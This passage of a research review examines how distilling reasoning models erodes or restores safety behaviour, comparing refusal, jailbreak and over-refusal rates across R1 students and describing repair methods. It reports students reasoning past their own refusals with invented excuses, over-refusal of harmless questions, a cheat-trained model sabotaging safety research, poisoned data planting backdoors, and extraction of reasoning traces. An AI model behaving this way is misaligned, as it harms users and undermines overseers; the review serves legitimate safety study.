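| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 95.6 → 89.2 | 19.5 → 28.3 |

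This is the best evidence that distillation can erode safety training, because it compares models with themselves before distillation. The three starting models all refused about 95 per cent of direct requests, and three of the four students refused fewer than half. A refusal rate can exaggerate a loss of safety if a model starts answering carefully instead of refusing, but that is unlikely to explain much here. Zhao and colleagues also report the share of safe answers to the jailbreaks for every student except s1.1-32B. It equals the share of refusals in all three cases, so their grader apparently treated refusing and being safe as the same thing.

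DeepSeek's own distilled model lost only 6.5 points, far fewer than OpenThinker and s1.1. Its result alone would have been a poor basis for estimating the losses in other distilled models.

The jailbreak results confirm the exception that Zhou and colleagues found. Two teams have now found the 70B student harder to jailbreak than Llama 3.3, though more than 70 per cent of the attacks still work. Both 32B students became easier to jailbreak, so this isn't a general benefit of distillation.

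### Students that had none

According to DeepSeek, the five smaller R1 students started from pretrained models, not Instruct models. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless describe their China Unicom study of all six students as a comparison before and after distillation, with the Instruct models as the "before". The table gives their results on the Chinese-language benchmark. The first column comes from the multiple-choice part, and the other two come from the risky questions.

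| Student | Risks recognised, chat model → student (per cent) | Questions refused (per cent) | Harmful answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 51.5 → 54.4 | 59.0 → 59.0 | 15.8 → 7.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.0 → 66.5 | 64.2 → 60.5 | 7.1 → 3.0 |
| Llama 8B | 69.2 → 76.5 | 60.7 → 59.4 | 3.7 → 3.0 |
| Qwen 14B | 91.6 → 81.9 | 63.9 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 1.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 87.7 → 82.1 | 63.7 → 62.9 | 0.0 → 0.9 |
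| Llama 70B | 87.4 → 82.6 | 52.5 → 55.1 | 6.9 → 3.5 |
| *R1 (teacher)* | *71.4* | *67.6* | *0.7* |

Four of the six distilled models recognised risks less often than the chat models, and two did so more often. Among the four, the 14B model scored 9.76 points lower. All six did worse on discrimination, where the 7B model's accuracy was 25 points lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally degrades safety.

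However, four of the six students gave fewer harmful answers than the chat models, and the average harm rate fell from 5.58 to 3.13 per cent. The 14B and 32B students gave more, but their baselines had given none. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 463 questions, in which case the 14B student would have given six harmful answers and the 32B four. On average, the students also steered the asker in a better direction less often than the chat models did (50.7 per cent of cases against 55.6 per cent). A reader who cares mainly about harmful answers could reasonably conclude from the same data that most of these students were safer than the chat models.

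Either way, the figures for the five smaller students don't measure erosion. Let $s_0$ be the safety score of the pretrained model, $s_c$ that of the chat model made from it, and $s_d$ that of the distilled student. Zhang and colleagues measured

$$s_d - s_c = (s_d - s_0) - (s_c - s_0).$$

The first bracket, $s_d - s_0$, is the effect of distillation, and the second is the effect of Alibaba's or Meta's chat training. If chat training raised the score by 20 points and distillation raised it by 10, the student would score 10 points below the chat model even though distillation had made it safer. None of these studies tested the pretrained models for safety, so $s_0$ is unknown, and we can't tell whether distillation made these five models more or less safe than the pretrained models they started from.

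The 70B student did start from an Instruct model, Llama 3.3, and its results in Chinese are mixed. It recognised fewer risks than Llama 3.3 but refused more questions and gave half as many harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had seen little Chinese in pretraining and that DeepSeek's samples partly made up for this. If so, distillation can weaken a model's safety behaviour in English while improving it in Chinese, and an English test would not show the improvement.

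In the same study, Zhang and colleagues give averages for the six students and for all seven models, so the teacher's scores can be calculated even though they aren't listed beside the students'. R1's refusal rate is $7 \times 60.54 - 6 \times 59.36 \approx 67.6$ per cent. R1 refused more often than any of its students and gave the smallest share of harmful answers, though the 32B student was only about one answer behind. But R1 was worse at recognising risks than four of the six. Anyone judging the students by R1's results would therefore overestimate how safely they respond and underestimate how well most of them recognise risks.

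The choice of chat model also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared the 1.5B and 7B students with chat models that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The smaller of these gave harmful answers to nearly 16 per cent of the questions, which is easy to improve on. These models are close relatives of the students, since DeepSeek also started from the mathematics versions of Qwen. But someone looking for a small general assistant would more likely download the ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is the baseline in the next study.

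### Bias, privacy and knowing when not to answer

Most of these tests are about refusing harmful requests. The audit by Kini and colleagues covers a wider range of behaviour and includes four of the R1 students: the 1.5B, 7B, 8B and 14B. The team asked the models to continue 1,200 offensive openings and scored the results for toxicity. They also asked the models whether they agreed with stereotypes and whether the narrator of a short everyday story had done something wrong. To test privacy, they asked for a person's email address or social security number that was included in the prompt. They also asked about news from late 2025, after every model's training data ended, where the right response is usually to admit ignorance.

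Kini and colleagues included Qwen3-4B-Instruct in their published averages for the chat models, but it has no distilled counterpart among the four students. The table excludes it to make the comparison fairer.

| Measure (per cent, except toxicity, which is a score out of 100) | Four chat models | Four R1 students | Students that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of continuations | 20.0 | 20.3 | 2 |
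| Stereotyped responses | 4.5 | 10.5 | 2 |
| Accuracy on short ethics questions | 53.4 | 52.5 | 2 |
| Short ethics questions refused | 0.7 | 32.0 | 4 |
| Personal details leaked after examples of leaking | 96.6 | 49.7 | 0 |
| Personal details leaked after examples of refusing | 27.9 | 5.1 | 1 |
| Questions about later events declined | 26.7 | 8.2 | 4 |

Two of the declines that Kini and colleagues report nearly disappear when the students are compared with their own baselines. Kini and colleagues compare them with chat models, for which they report toxicity of 17.7 and 59.1 per cent accuracy on the ethics questions.

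The effect of distillation on toxicity and bias varied with the model and the prompt, which even the corrected averages don't show. Toxicity roughly doubled in the 1.5B student, from 11.9 to 23.3, and more than doubled in the Llama 8B student, but it halved in the 7B student. Almost all of the rise in stereotyping came from the 1.5B student, which gave stereotyped responses 39 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for its baseline. The 7B and 14B students stereotyped as often as their baselines. When Kini and colleagues instructed the models to be offensive, the Llama 8B student's toxicity was 50.1 and that of Llama's chat model was 8.1. But when they told the same two models to hate a particular group, the student gave stereotyped responses 22 per cent of the time and the chat model 79 per cent.

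The changes in refusal are more consistent. All four students refused many more of the harmless ethics questions, and the 1.5B student refused half of them. With longer stories, the average refusal rate rose to 74 per cent. Yet all four were also less likely to decline questions about events they could not have known about. The 14B student declined 0.4 per cent of these, while its baseline declined 24.4 per cent. Compared with a chat model, such a student is therefore more likely to refuse questions it could answer and more likely to guess at ones it can't.

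Zhou and colleagues found almost no over-refusal in the 70B student on XSTest, so the problem may be limited to certain kinds of question or to smaller models.

The students did best on privacy. When the prompt included three examples of an assistant giving out personal details, the chat models nearly always did the same, while the students did so about half the time. However, the students explicitly refused only about 15 per cent of these requests. In more than a third, they neither refused nor leaked the detail, perhaps because they failed to find it in the prompt rather than because they were being discreet. That still protects the person concerned, but a more capable student might find the detail and leak it.

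Kini and colleagues also report a much worse result on plainly harmful requests. On an adversarial set called HADES, the safety score fell from 80 per cent for chat models to 20 per cent for distilled ones. Their results for individual models omit this test, so we can't tell whether all the distilled models did badly or one or two pulled the score down. This result therefore deserves less weight than the similar falls that Zhao and colleagues document model by model.

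The audit's broader purpose was to compare distillation with two other ways of producing a reasoning model, labelled in the audit as supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The distilled models had the lowest average toxicity, at 20.3, compared with 31.4 for those trained by reinforcement learning and 41.9 for those in the fine-tuning group. Even after being shown examples of refusing, the fine-tuned models leaked personal details 83 per cent of the time.

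However, most of the models in the other two groups are also products of distillation. The fine-tuning group consists of s1.1 models, which learned from a larger model's reasoning traces, and Zhao and colleagues classify the 32-billion-parameter version as distilled. The reinforcement-learning group includes Qwen3-4B, one of the small models that Alibaba's team says it trained on the outputs of larger ones. It also includes DeepScaleR-1.5B, which its developers made by further training the 1.5B R1 student, and the two have nearly identical toxicity scores (23.6 and 23.3). The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether distillation is safer than the alternatives, but it does show that distilled models can differ greatly from one another.

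The smaller s1.1 models refused 83 per cent of harmless ethics questions on average in Kini and colleagues' tests. The 32B version failed to refuse half of the harmful requests in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

### How harmful the unsafe answers are

Counting unsafe answers doesn't distinguish a vague paragraph from a workable plan. Zhou and colleagues therefore took the AirBench questions to which both the student and Llama 3.3 had given unsafe answers, and used two reward models, which are programs trained to rate responses, to score how helpful each answer was to the person asking. The student's answers scored higher than Llama's, and R1's scored higher than those of the chat model DeepSeek-V3. The researchers noticed that the reasoning models' answers were more detailed and better structured, which would make them more useful to a criminal but might also raise a reward model's score without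 adding much substance.

The phishing conversations give a more concrete measure of danger, a score from 0 to 5 for persuasion, rapport and argument. The student averaged 1.96, somewhat higher than its starting model, Llama 3.3 (1.61), and considerably lower than its teacher, R1 (2.89). Llama 3.3 also graded the conversations, so the exact figures are open to doubt.

A student also writes a reasoning trace, which can be less safe than its answer. Zhou and colleagues graded the 70B student's traces and answers separately. On AirBench, 40.4 per cent of traces were safe, compared with 46.0 per cent of answers. On the code-interpreter test, the figures were 35.0 and 43.2 per cent. In one of their examples, a user asks how to get into the United Nations' computer networks, and the R1 model goes through phishing and attacks on suppliers in its trace before refusing in its answer. Hiding the trace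 would help, but someone who runs the model at home can read everything it produces.

Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried jailbreaks on the 70B student. About 80 per cent of its traces and 72 per cent of its answers were unsafe. In 17 per cent of cases an unsafe trace came before a safe answer, and in 8 per cent a safe trace came before an unsafe answer. A tester would need to read both the traces and the answers to catch both kinds of failure.

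### A student tested under its teacher's name

To interpret these comparisons, readers need to know which model each researcher tested, and with the R1 family this is not always obvious. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-R1 gave unsafe responses to 12 per cent of 1,260 harmful prompts, ten times the rate of OpenAI's o3-mini. They specify a "70b version" of R1 in the abstract and methods section, but call it simply DeepSeek-R1 in the title, results table and conclusion.

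Arrieta and colleagues appear to have tested the student that DeepSeek made from Llama 3.3, since it is the only model in the R1 family with 70 billion parameters. Their hardware is consistent with this, because they ran the model on a single card with 48 gigabytes of memory and explain that larger versions were incompatible with their equipment. At 16 bits, even the student is far too large for that card, so they probably tested a quantized copy. They used Ollama, a program for running models locally, with its default settings, which also capped each response at 2,048 tokens.

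The mistake is understandable, since DeepSeek put "R1" in the names of all six students. It matters because Zhou and colleagues found differences of as much as 15 points between the student and R1 on a single test. Someone who wants to know whether R1 is safe learns little from the 12 per cent figure, and someone looking for tests of the 70B student could easily overlook the paper.

The study can't show what distillation did, either, because Arrieta and colleagues tested neither Llama 3.3 nor R1 itself. Their comparison with o3-mini is also uneven, as they acknowledge. OpenAI's service blocked 565 of the 1,260 prompts as policy violations, apparently before they reached o3-mini. The researchers counted these as safe, although the distilled model had no such filter.

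The study does add another measurement of the 70B student, whose scores vary so much between tests that one score means little on its own. The model gave unsafe responses to 12 per cent of Arrieta and colleagues' prompts and 54 per cent of AirBench's. It failed to refuse 11 per cent of the requests in StrongREJECT, and it gave harmful answers to 3.5 per cent of Zhang and colleagues' questions in Chinese. The prompts, graders and definitions of harm all differed. One can tell whether a 12 per cent failure rate is good or bad for a model of this kind only by putting the same prompts to its teacher or its starting model.

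### Where the evidence is firm and where it is missing

The best-supported finding is that distillation can remove much of a chat model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons of four students from three developers, although the loss was small in the student from DeepSeek. It is also fairly clear that testing the teacher or the matched baseline is not a reliable substitute for testing the student, since students have been both safer and less safe than each of them. This supports the main premise of those who want every release tested. The harm rates in Chinese and the privacy results contradict the stronger claim that distilled models are always less safe.

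There is much less evidence about how distillation affected the safety of the five R1 students that began as pretrained models. To find out, someone would have to run the same safety tests on the pretrained weights, which are still available. Pretrained models tend to continue a question instead of answering it, but a prompt with a few example questions and answers would get around this.

Comparisons with the teacher are also scarce. Of these five studies, only Zhou and colleagues' compares a student with the teacher in English, and it covers only the 70B student. The 32B student appears only in Zhang and colleagues' Chinese tests, even though it is about the largest R1 student that fits on a high-end gaming card when quantized to 4 bits.

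The gap in evidence is widest for newer models. Qwen3-4B, from 2025, comes closest to being an exception. Its toxicity score in thinking mode was 34.9, compared with 8.6 for a chat version that Alibaba released later, but that version is a matched baseline, not the starting model. Alibaba used on-policy distillation for its small models, which might make a student follow its teacher's safety behaviour more closely. Kini and colleagues did not test Qwen3-4B's teachers, so their results can't show whether it does. None of the five studies includes a student released in 2026.

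## What changes safety behaviour in distillation, and what restores it

Distillation has removed most refusals in some student models and hardly any in others, so a single cause is unlikely. The best-supported explanation is that almost any further training, including distillation, can weaken a model's refusals, even when every example is harmless. Developers can repair much of the damage, and the methods that reduce reasoning ability the least rely on the student's own outputs.

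### Safety examples the student never saw

A student model learns only from the text that its developer sampled from the teacher. Most of DeepSeek's samples were mathematics and code, probably generated before R1's safety training, so the students could not have learned from them any caution that R1 acquired later.

If missing safety examples were the whole problem, adding them should solve it. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *THINKSAFE*, when they retrained the 1.5B, 7B and 8B R1 students on several safety datasets. Retraining on SafeChain, a dataset of reasoning traces and answers that R1 itself wrote, reduced harmful answers only modestly. Averaged over three benchmarks, their share fell from 67 to 61 per cent in the 1.5B student, from 58 to 50 in the 7B and from 52 to 44 in the 8B.

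STAR-1, a more selective dataset, did far better on one of the three students. A larger model wrote the traces with safety policies to guide it, and a grading model picked the best 1,000. Training on these cut the 8B student's rate of harmful answers to 14 per cent, but the rate was still 50 per cent for the 7B and 63 per cent for the 1.5B. The 8B student started from a general Llama model and the other two from Qwen models specialised for mathematics, which may explain why a thousand examples were enough only for the 8B.

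Leaving refusals out of the training data also can't explain why a student refuses less than it did before distillation. Without refusals to learn from, the student gains no new caution, but it should keep the caution it had. OpenThinker-7B lost more than half of its refusals, so something in the training must have weakened its existing tendency to refuse.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

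Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*. They took three small chat models that already had safety training and distilled each from a larger model of the same family, using a standard set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions. Half of the training signal came from the dataset's reference answers and half from matching the teacher's probabilities for each token.

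They also varied the prompt template, the format of the training text. Some students trained on text in a chat template, which uses special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Others trained on the same words as plain text. They then tested every student in the usual chat template on four public sets of harmful requests. The table covers HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the two on which attacks succeeded most often.

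| Student and test | Attack success before distillation (per cent) | After plain-text training | After chat-template training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

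Chat-template training did more damage than plain-text training in every row of the table. It also taught the students more. Their scores for overlap with reference answers rose from 20–22 points to 29 or 30, compared with 24 or 25 after plain-text training. Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals are tied to the markers for the user's and assistant's turns, and that training on thousands of helpful answers in the same format weakens this link.

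The teacher may have contributed little to the decline in safety. When the team trained the models on the reference answers alone, in the chat template, attack success on SORRY-Bench reached 53.2 per cent for Gemma and 41.7 per cent for Qwen, slightly higher than with a teacher. Llama was the exception, with a HarmBench attack success rate of 22.5 per cent without a teacher and 39.8 per cent with one.

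Budathoki and colleagues tested whether the teacher's or the student's template mattered more by giving the two models different formats. They conclude that the student's template matters most, but their results support this poorly. Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3 per cent when only the student used the chat template, 16.9 when only the teacher did, and 51.4 when both did. Most of the harm appeared only when the two formats matched. Perhaps a student learns less from a teacher that uses a different format, and the mismatch protects refusals by making distillation less effective.

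The team also looked inside the models. For each layer it computed a refusal direction, the difference between the average internal activity on harmful prompts, $h^{\text{harm}}$, and on harmless ones, $h^{\text{safe}}$, scaled to length one:

$$r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h^{\text{harm}}] - \mathbb{E}[h^{\text{safe}}]}{\lVert \mathbb{E}[h^{\text{harm}}] - \mathbb{E}[h^{\text{safe}}] \rVert}.$$

A cosine similarity of 1 between the directions before and after training means that the direction has not changed. Similarity stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 after plain-text training, but fell to 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama after chat-template training. This suggests that chat-template training changes the models internally, not just their wording. But the measure can miss changes in safety behaviour, since attack success on HarmBench more than doubled for Llama after plain-text training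 even though similarity was 0.97.

Budathoki and colleagues cautiously recommend plain-text training where safety comes first, but its protection depends on how people later run the model. When tested without the chat template, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0 per cent of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9 per cent for its starting model. It also did worse on HarmBench than the student trained with the chat template. Training on equal parts of the two formats gave Gemma nearly all the gain in usefulness but left its SORRY-Bench rate at 38.9 per cent.

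The experiment involved no reasoning traces, mathematics or code, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA). DeepSeek trained its distilled models on far more text and much longer answers. The experiment shows that harmless data can erode refusals, but not how much of the erosion in OpenThinker or s1.1 happened this way.

### Safety training that backfires

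Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the China Unicom researchers, found that training students on a careful teacher's refusals mostly made them less safe, not safer as one would expect. For *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, they collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three chat models on them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the grader.

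| Model | Attack success before (per cent) | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| *o1-mini (teacher)* | *3.1* | | |

Of the three rises in the middle column, only Llama's was within the variation between training runs. Gemma did nearly as badly (19.8 per cent) when the team trained all its weights instead of using LoRA.

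The team offers three explanations. The student may amplify the teacher's rare mistakes, forget older safety training while learning the new task, or learn the wrong lesson from "boundary" answers, which a small student may not distinguish well from compliance. In these answers, o1-mini neither refused outright nor gave anything dangerous, for instance by discussing a controversial piece of history with care. A grading model put a third of o1-mini's answers in this group.

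Only the last explanation was tested in its own experiment, shown in the right-hand column. Training on short, plain refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, and halved Gemma's attack success rate compared with training on the full dataset. But the grading model had classed 57 per cent of the answers as simple and 33 per cent as boundary, so keeping only the simple ones also removed the remaining tenth, which may have included answers in which o1-mini complied. The improvement could therefore have come from removing confusing answers, removing bad ones, or both. Amplification remains a conjecture, since nobody varied the number of the teacher's mistakes to see whether the number of the student's mistakes changed too.

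Qwen appeared to become less safe in Swahili after training because it got better at answering in the language. Before training, 87 per cent of its Swahili answers were incoherent or irrelevant, so they were safe only because the model couldn't answer properly. After training, that share fell by about ten percentage points, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

The experiments by Lee and colleagues include a second case of backfiring, this time with reasoning traces. The R1-written SafeChain data that slightly helped R1's students made some Qwen3 models much less safe. On StrongREJECT's direct requests, the share of harmful answers rose from 4 to 39 per cent for Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 41 per cent for Qwen3-4B. Before this training, both models had been considerably safer than R1's students, which still gave harmful answers to about half or more of such requests after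 it. The data seems to have moved every student towards the same level, which made some safer and others less safe.

SafeChain's data filtering may have contributed. SafeChain sampled five answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if a safety classifier accepted all five. If the teacher answers a prompt safely with probability $\alpha$, the prompt survives with probability $\alpha^5$, which is 77 per cent at $\alpha = 0.95$ but only 17 per cent at $\alpha = 0.7$. The filter therefore discards most of the prompts that the teacher answers inconsistently, which are the ones where safe examples would help the student most.

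### Reasoning around a refusal

Reasoning is another way a student can become less safe, because it can identify a request as harmful and then reason its way to answering anyway. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, 2025) describes this in models that had received only harmless training in mathematics or code, including R1 students and s1.1. In a typical trace, the model notes the danger, then assumes that the user is a security professional or has some other good reason for asking, although nothing in the prompt suggests this.

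Yong and Bach also measured the models' internal representations of harm. After the invented excuse, these representations appeared to indicate that the request was less harmful than they had a few sentences earlier. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training data was enough to keep the models they trained safe, which suggests that the habit is easier to prevent than its seriousness might imply. This account assumes that the excuse in the trace helps produce the answer and isn't merely written alongside it, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

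A retraining experiment indirectly supports the idea that students reason their way past refusals. Lee and colleagues removed the reasoning from their training examples for harmful prompts, leaving only the refusals, but kept the full traces for harmless ones. The 7B R1 student's overall failure score, which averages harmful answers and over-refusal, was 44.4 per cent after this training, compared with 29.5 per cent when the traces were left in. The 8B student's score was 33.7 per cent, compared with 19.1. Students that reason their way past refusals would plausibly need training examples in which the reasoning ends in a refusal. However, the smallest Qwen3 model did slightly better without the traces, and switching between thinking and not thinking may itself have disrupted the R1 students.

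### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a teacher model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. They gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. When they used a teacher trained to be malicious, about a tenth of the student's answers to neutral questions were malicious, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with sinister associations. Traits also passed through code and worked mathematics problems, which are the main content of a reasoning dataset.

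The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem: if two models start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. This guarantee doesn't extend to models that start from different weights.

That makes subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for what happened to the R1 students. DeepSeek built R1 on its own base model and the students on Qwen and Llama. A compact student normally has fewer parameters than its teacher, so it can't have started from the same weights. Subliminal learning is a more realistic risk when a developer makes the student by cutting parts out of the teacher, or trains a model on its own outputs.

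Narrow training can also change a model's character when teacher and student are unrelated. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Owain Evans, one of Cloud's co-authors, described a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on coding tasks. When Anthropic had it help with safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

Someone could exploit these effects on purpose. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a Claude model, when told to try and given many attempts, could write training data that passed a safety screen but still made a small research model misaligned. In November, Clarke and colleagues found that poisoned data with little effect on its own can plant a backdoor (bad behaviour that appears only under certain conditions) once someone adds clean, contrasting examples. Both were deliberate tests, and neither shows that ordinary distillation data contains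 anything similar. Even so, the results mean that a developer who finds no harmful content in any teacher sample still has to test the student.

### Is unauthorised distillation a safety problem?

These mechanisms are relevant to a dispute over who may distil from whose models. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, defined adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Two months later, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented the practice as a safety issue and stressed the need to protect exact reasoning traces, particularly because of cyberattacks.

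Other developers make much the same case. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, an industry body's brief, malicious actors can copy a model's core abilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) makes the same point about safeguards and estimates that new defences have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The argument has two premises, that distillation transfers dangerous skills and that it does not transfer the safeguards.

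*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an OpenAI experiment in which student models trained on exact reasoning traces outperformed those trained on summaries in coding and defensive security tasks. OpenAI has therefore made the traces harder to extract. In its own tests, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

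The second premise is also roughly right, though "leaves behind" is too simple. Distilled models sometimes keep or even gain safety behaviour, as the 70B model distilled from R1 did against jailbreaks. But a hosted service's filters and account bans never transfer.

The evidence doesn't show that permission to distil affects a student's safety. DeepSeek allowed anyone to distil R1 and made the students itself, yet their refusals were still weak. Budathoki and colleagues found the same erosion using open-weight teachers and harmless instructions. An unauthorised distiller may well care less about safety or want a model for attacks, but that concerns the distiller's motives. To show that permission itself makes a difference, someone would have to compare authorised and unauthorised students of similar teachers on the same safety tests.

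Critics also point out that distillation is common. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it an industry standard and using closed models for it a longstanding grey area. Its examples include NVIDIA's Nemotron models, distilled largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the research institute Ai2's Olmo models, distilled from a mix of open and closed models. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, which is a reason to examine its argument closely but doesn't refute it.

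Hiding the traces could also make students less safe. A distiller who sees only final answers can copy refusals but not the reasoning behind them, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues had to with o1-mini. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, bare refusals usually made worse training data for R1 students than refusals with reasoning. Withholding traces may therefore make students less careful as well as less skilled, though nobody seems to have tested this. Someone worried about cyberattacks might still accept less careful students if they are also less skilled.

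### Retraining a student on its own answers

A developer who finds a distilled model unsafe can retrain it. The China Unicom team did this for the R1 family after testing it in Chinese, and released the retrained models. The team reported that this targeted training improved safety significantly with no notable loss of reasoning. However, its benchmark, CHiSafetyBench, consists of risky material, so a retrained model that had also begun to refuse harmless questions could still score well.

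Crude repairs risk over-refusal. DirectRefusal, one method that Lee and colleagues tested, teaches a model to write a short fixed thought and then refuse. It cut the 8B R1 student's harmful answers from 52 to 22 per cent, but the student also refused half of the harmless XSTest prompts and lost nearly five points on reasoning benchmarks.

ThinkSafe trains the student model on its own answers. For each harmful prompt, the researchers add an instruction saying that the prompt is harmful and that the model should refuse. The student then writes a reasoning trace and a refusal in its own style. It answers harmless prompts as usual. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe answers, and the researchers train the student on the rest, without the added instruction.

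The reasoning behind this is mathematical. Let $p$ be the student before retraining, $\alpha$ the probability that the classifier accepts its answer to a given prompt, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of its accepted answers. For any other source of training answers $r$ that the classifier always accepts,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+}).$$

The first term on the right is the distance from the student's existing behaviour that safety requires, and it is the same for every source of answers. The second is any extra distance, which is zero only when the answers follow the distribution of the student's own accepted answers. An outside teacher increases this extra distance because it writes differently from the student. On harmless prompts, the training target's expected score, such as its accuracy in mathematics, can change by at most $1 - \alpha$, which is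 two percentage points if the classifier accepts 98 per cent of answers.

The added instruction changes the distribution on harmful prompts, so ThinkSafe is closer to the student than a teacher would be only if certain conditions hold. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that a small distance doesn't guarantee good results. The table gives their measurements, with harmful answers averaged over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and reasoning scores averaged over four mathematics and science benchmarks.

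| Student, before → after ThinkSafe | Harmful answers (per cent) | Harmless prompts refused (per cent) | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67.0 → 55.9 | 0.0 → 1.2 | 53.8 → 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.9 → 39.2 | 1.2 → 0.4 | 69.2 → 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.0 → 24.9 | 0.4 → 1.6 | 67.7 → 67.6 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6 → 37.4 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8 → 5.8 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
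| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 5.6 | 0.4 → 1.2 | 76.1 → 78.4 |

The side effects are small in every row of the table, but the safety gains vary widely, and the R1 students remain far from safe. ThinkSafe is based on the assumption that a model can already recognise harm and only needs prompting to act on it. Lee and colleagues warn that this may not hold for models built without safety training, and DeepSeek says the starting models of all three R1 students in the table had none. STAR-1, which uses outside examples, made the 8B student safer than ThinkSafe did, with 14 per cent harmful answers, but the student also refused 12 per cent of harmless prompts and lost three points on reasoning.

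Safety data written by another model can reduce reasoning ability much more than that. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on safety data from the 1.5B R1 student, a model of similar size. Retraining the smallest Qwen3 model on self-generated data was also quick. It took about three hours on two data-centre processors, including the time to generate the data, compared with 21 hours for reinforcement learning.

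The classifier Llama Guard 3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and graded harmful answers in the tests. A student model may have learned to write in ways that this classifier rates as safe, so testing with another grader would make the gains more convincing.

### Changing only a few tokens

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, try to protect a model's other abilities by restricting what retraining can touch. They first make a temporary safety teacher by adding the refusal direction to the model's internal activity, which makes it refuse everything, harmless requests included. By comparing its word choices with those of the normal model, they find the 50 tokens that the change favours most consistently, such as those for "sorry" or "illegal". The student then writes its own answers to 100 harmful prompts, and on-policy distillation adjusts it towards the teacher, with a loss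 that counts only this set $S$ of tokens:

$$L = \sum_{v \in S} \pi_{\text{student}}(v) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{student}}(v)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(v)}.$$

Across seven safety benchmarks, the average attack success rate fell from 2.9 to 0.9 per cent in Qwen3-4B-Instruct and to about a third of its former level in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The two Llama models improved less, from 5.3 to 4.1 per cent and from 3.8 to 3.5 per cent. Average scores on general ability never fell by more than 0.75 points. When Li and colleagues applied the loss to the whole vocabulary instead, all four models scored lower in mathematics and coding, so restricting the loss seems to help.

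All four were ordinary chat models that already refused most harmful requests. Nobody has yet shown that SafeSteer works on a distilled reasoner, whose trace may run for thousands of tokens before any refusal. Li and colleagues also say the method needs a model that can already refuse. The evidence on over-refusal is indirect. The students' win rates on everyday instructions dropped by at most two points, so they hadn't copied the teacher's habit of refusing everything. But everyday instructions rarely sound dangerous the way XSTest's prompts do.

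The method is also sensitive to how the tokens are chosen. In one variant, the team chose them from answers by the normal Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of the safety teacher. The selection filled up with line breaks, and after training the attack success rate on one benchmark rose from 1 to 75 per cent. A developer who repaired a student this way and skipped the final safety test could release a model much less safe than the original.

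### Safety traces from a stronger teacher

Deliberative alignment teaches careful reasoning more directly. A strong reasoning model receives a harmful prompt and the text of the relevant safety policy, then writes a trace that applies the policy before answering. The developer filters these responses, deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the student on what remains, so that the student learns to recall the rules without being shown them.

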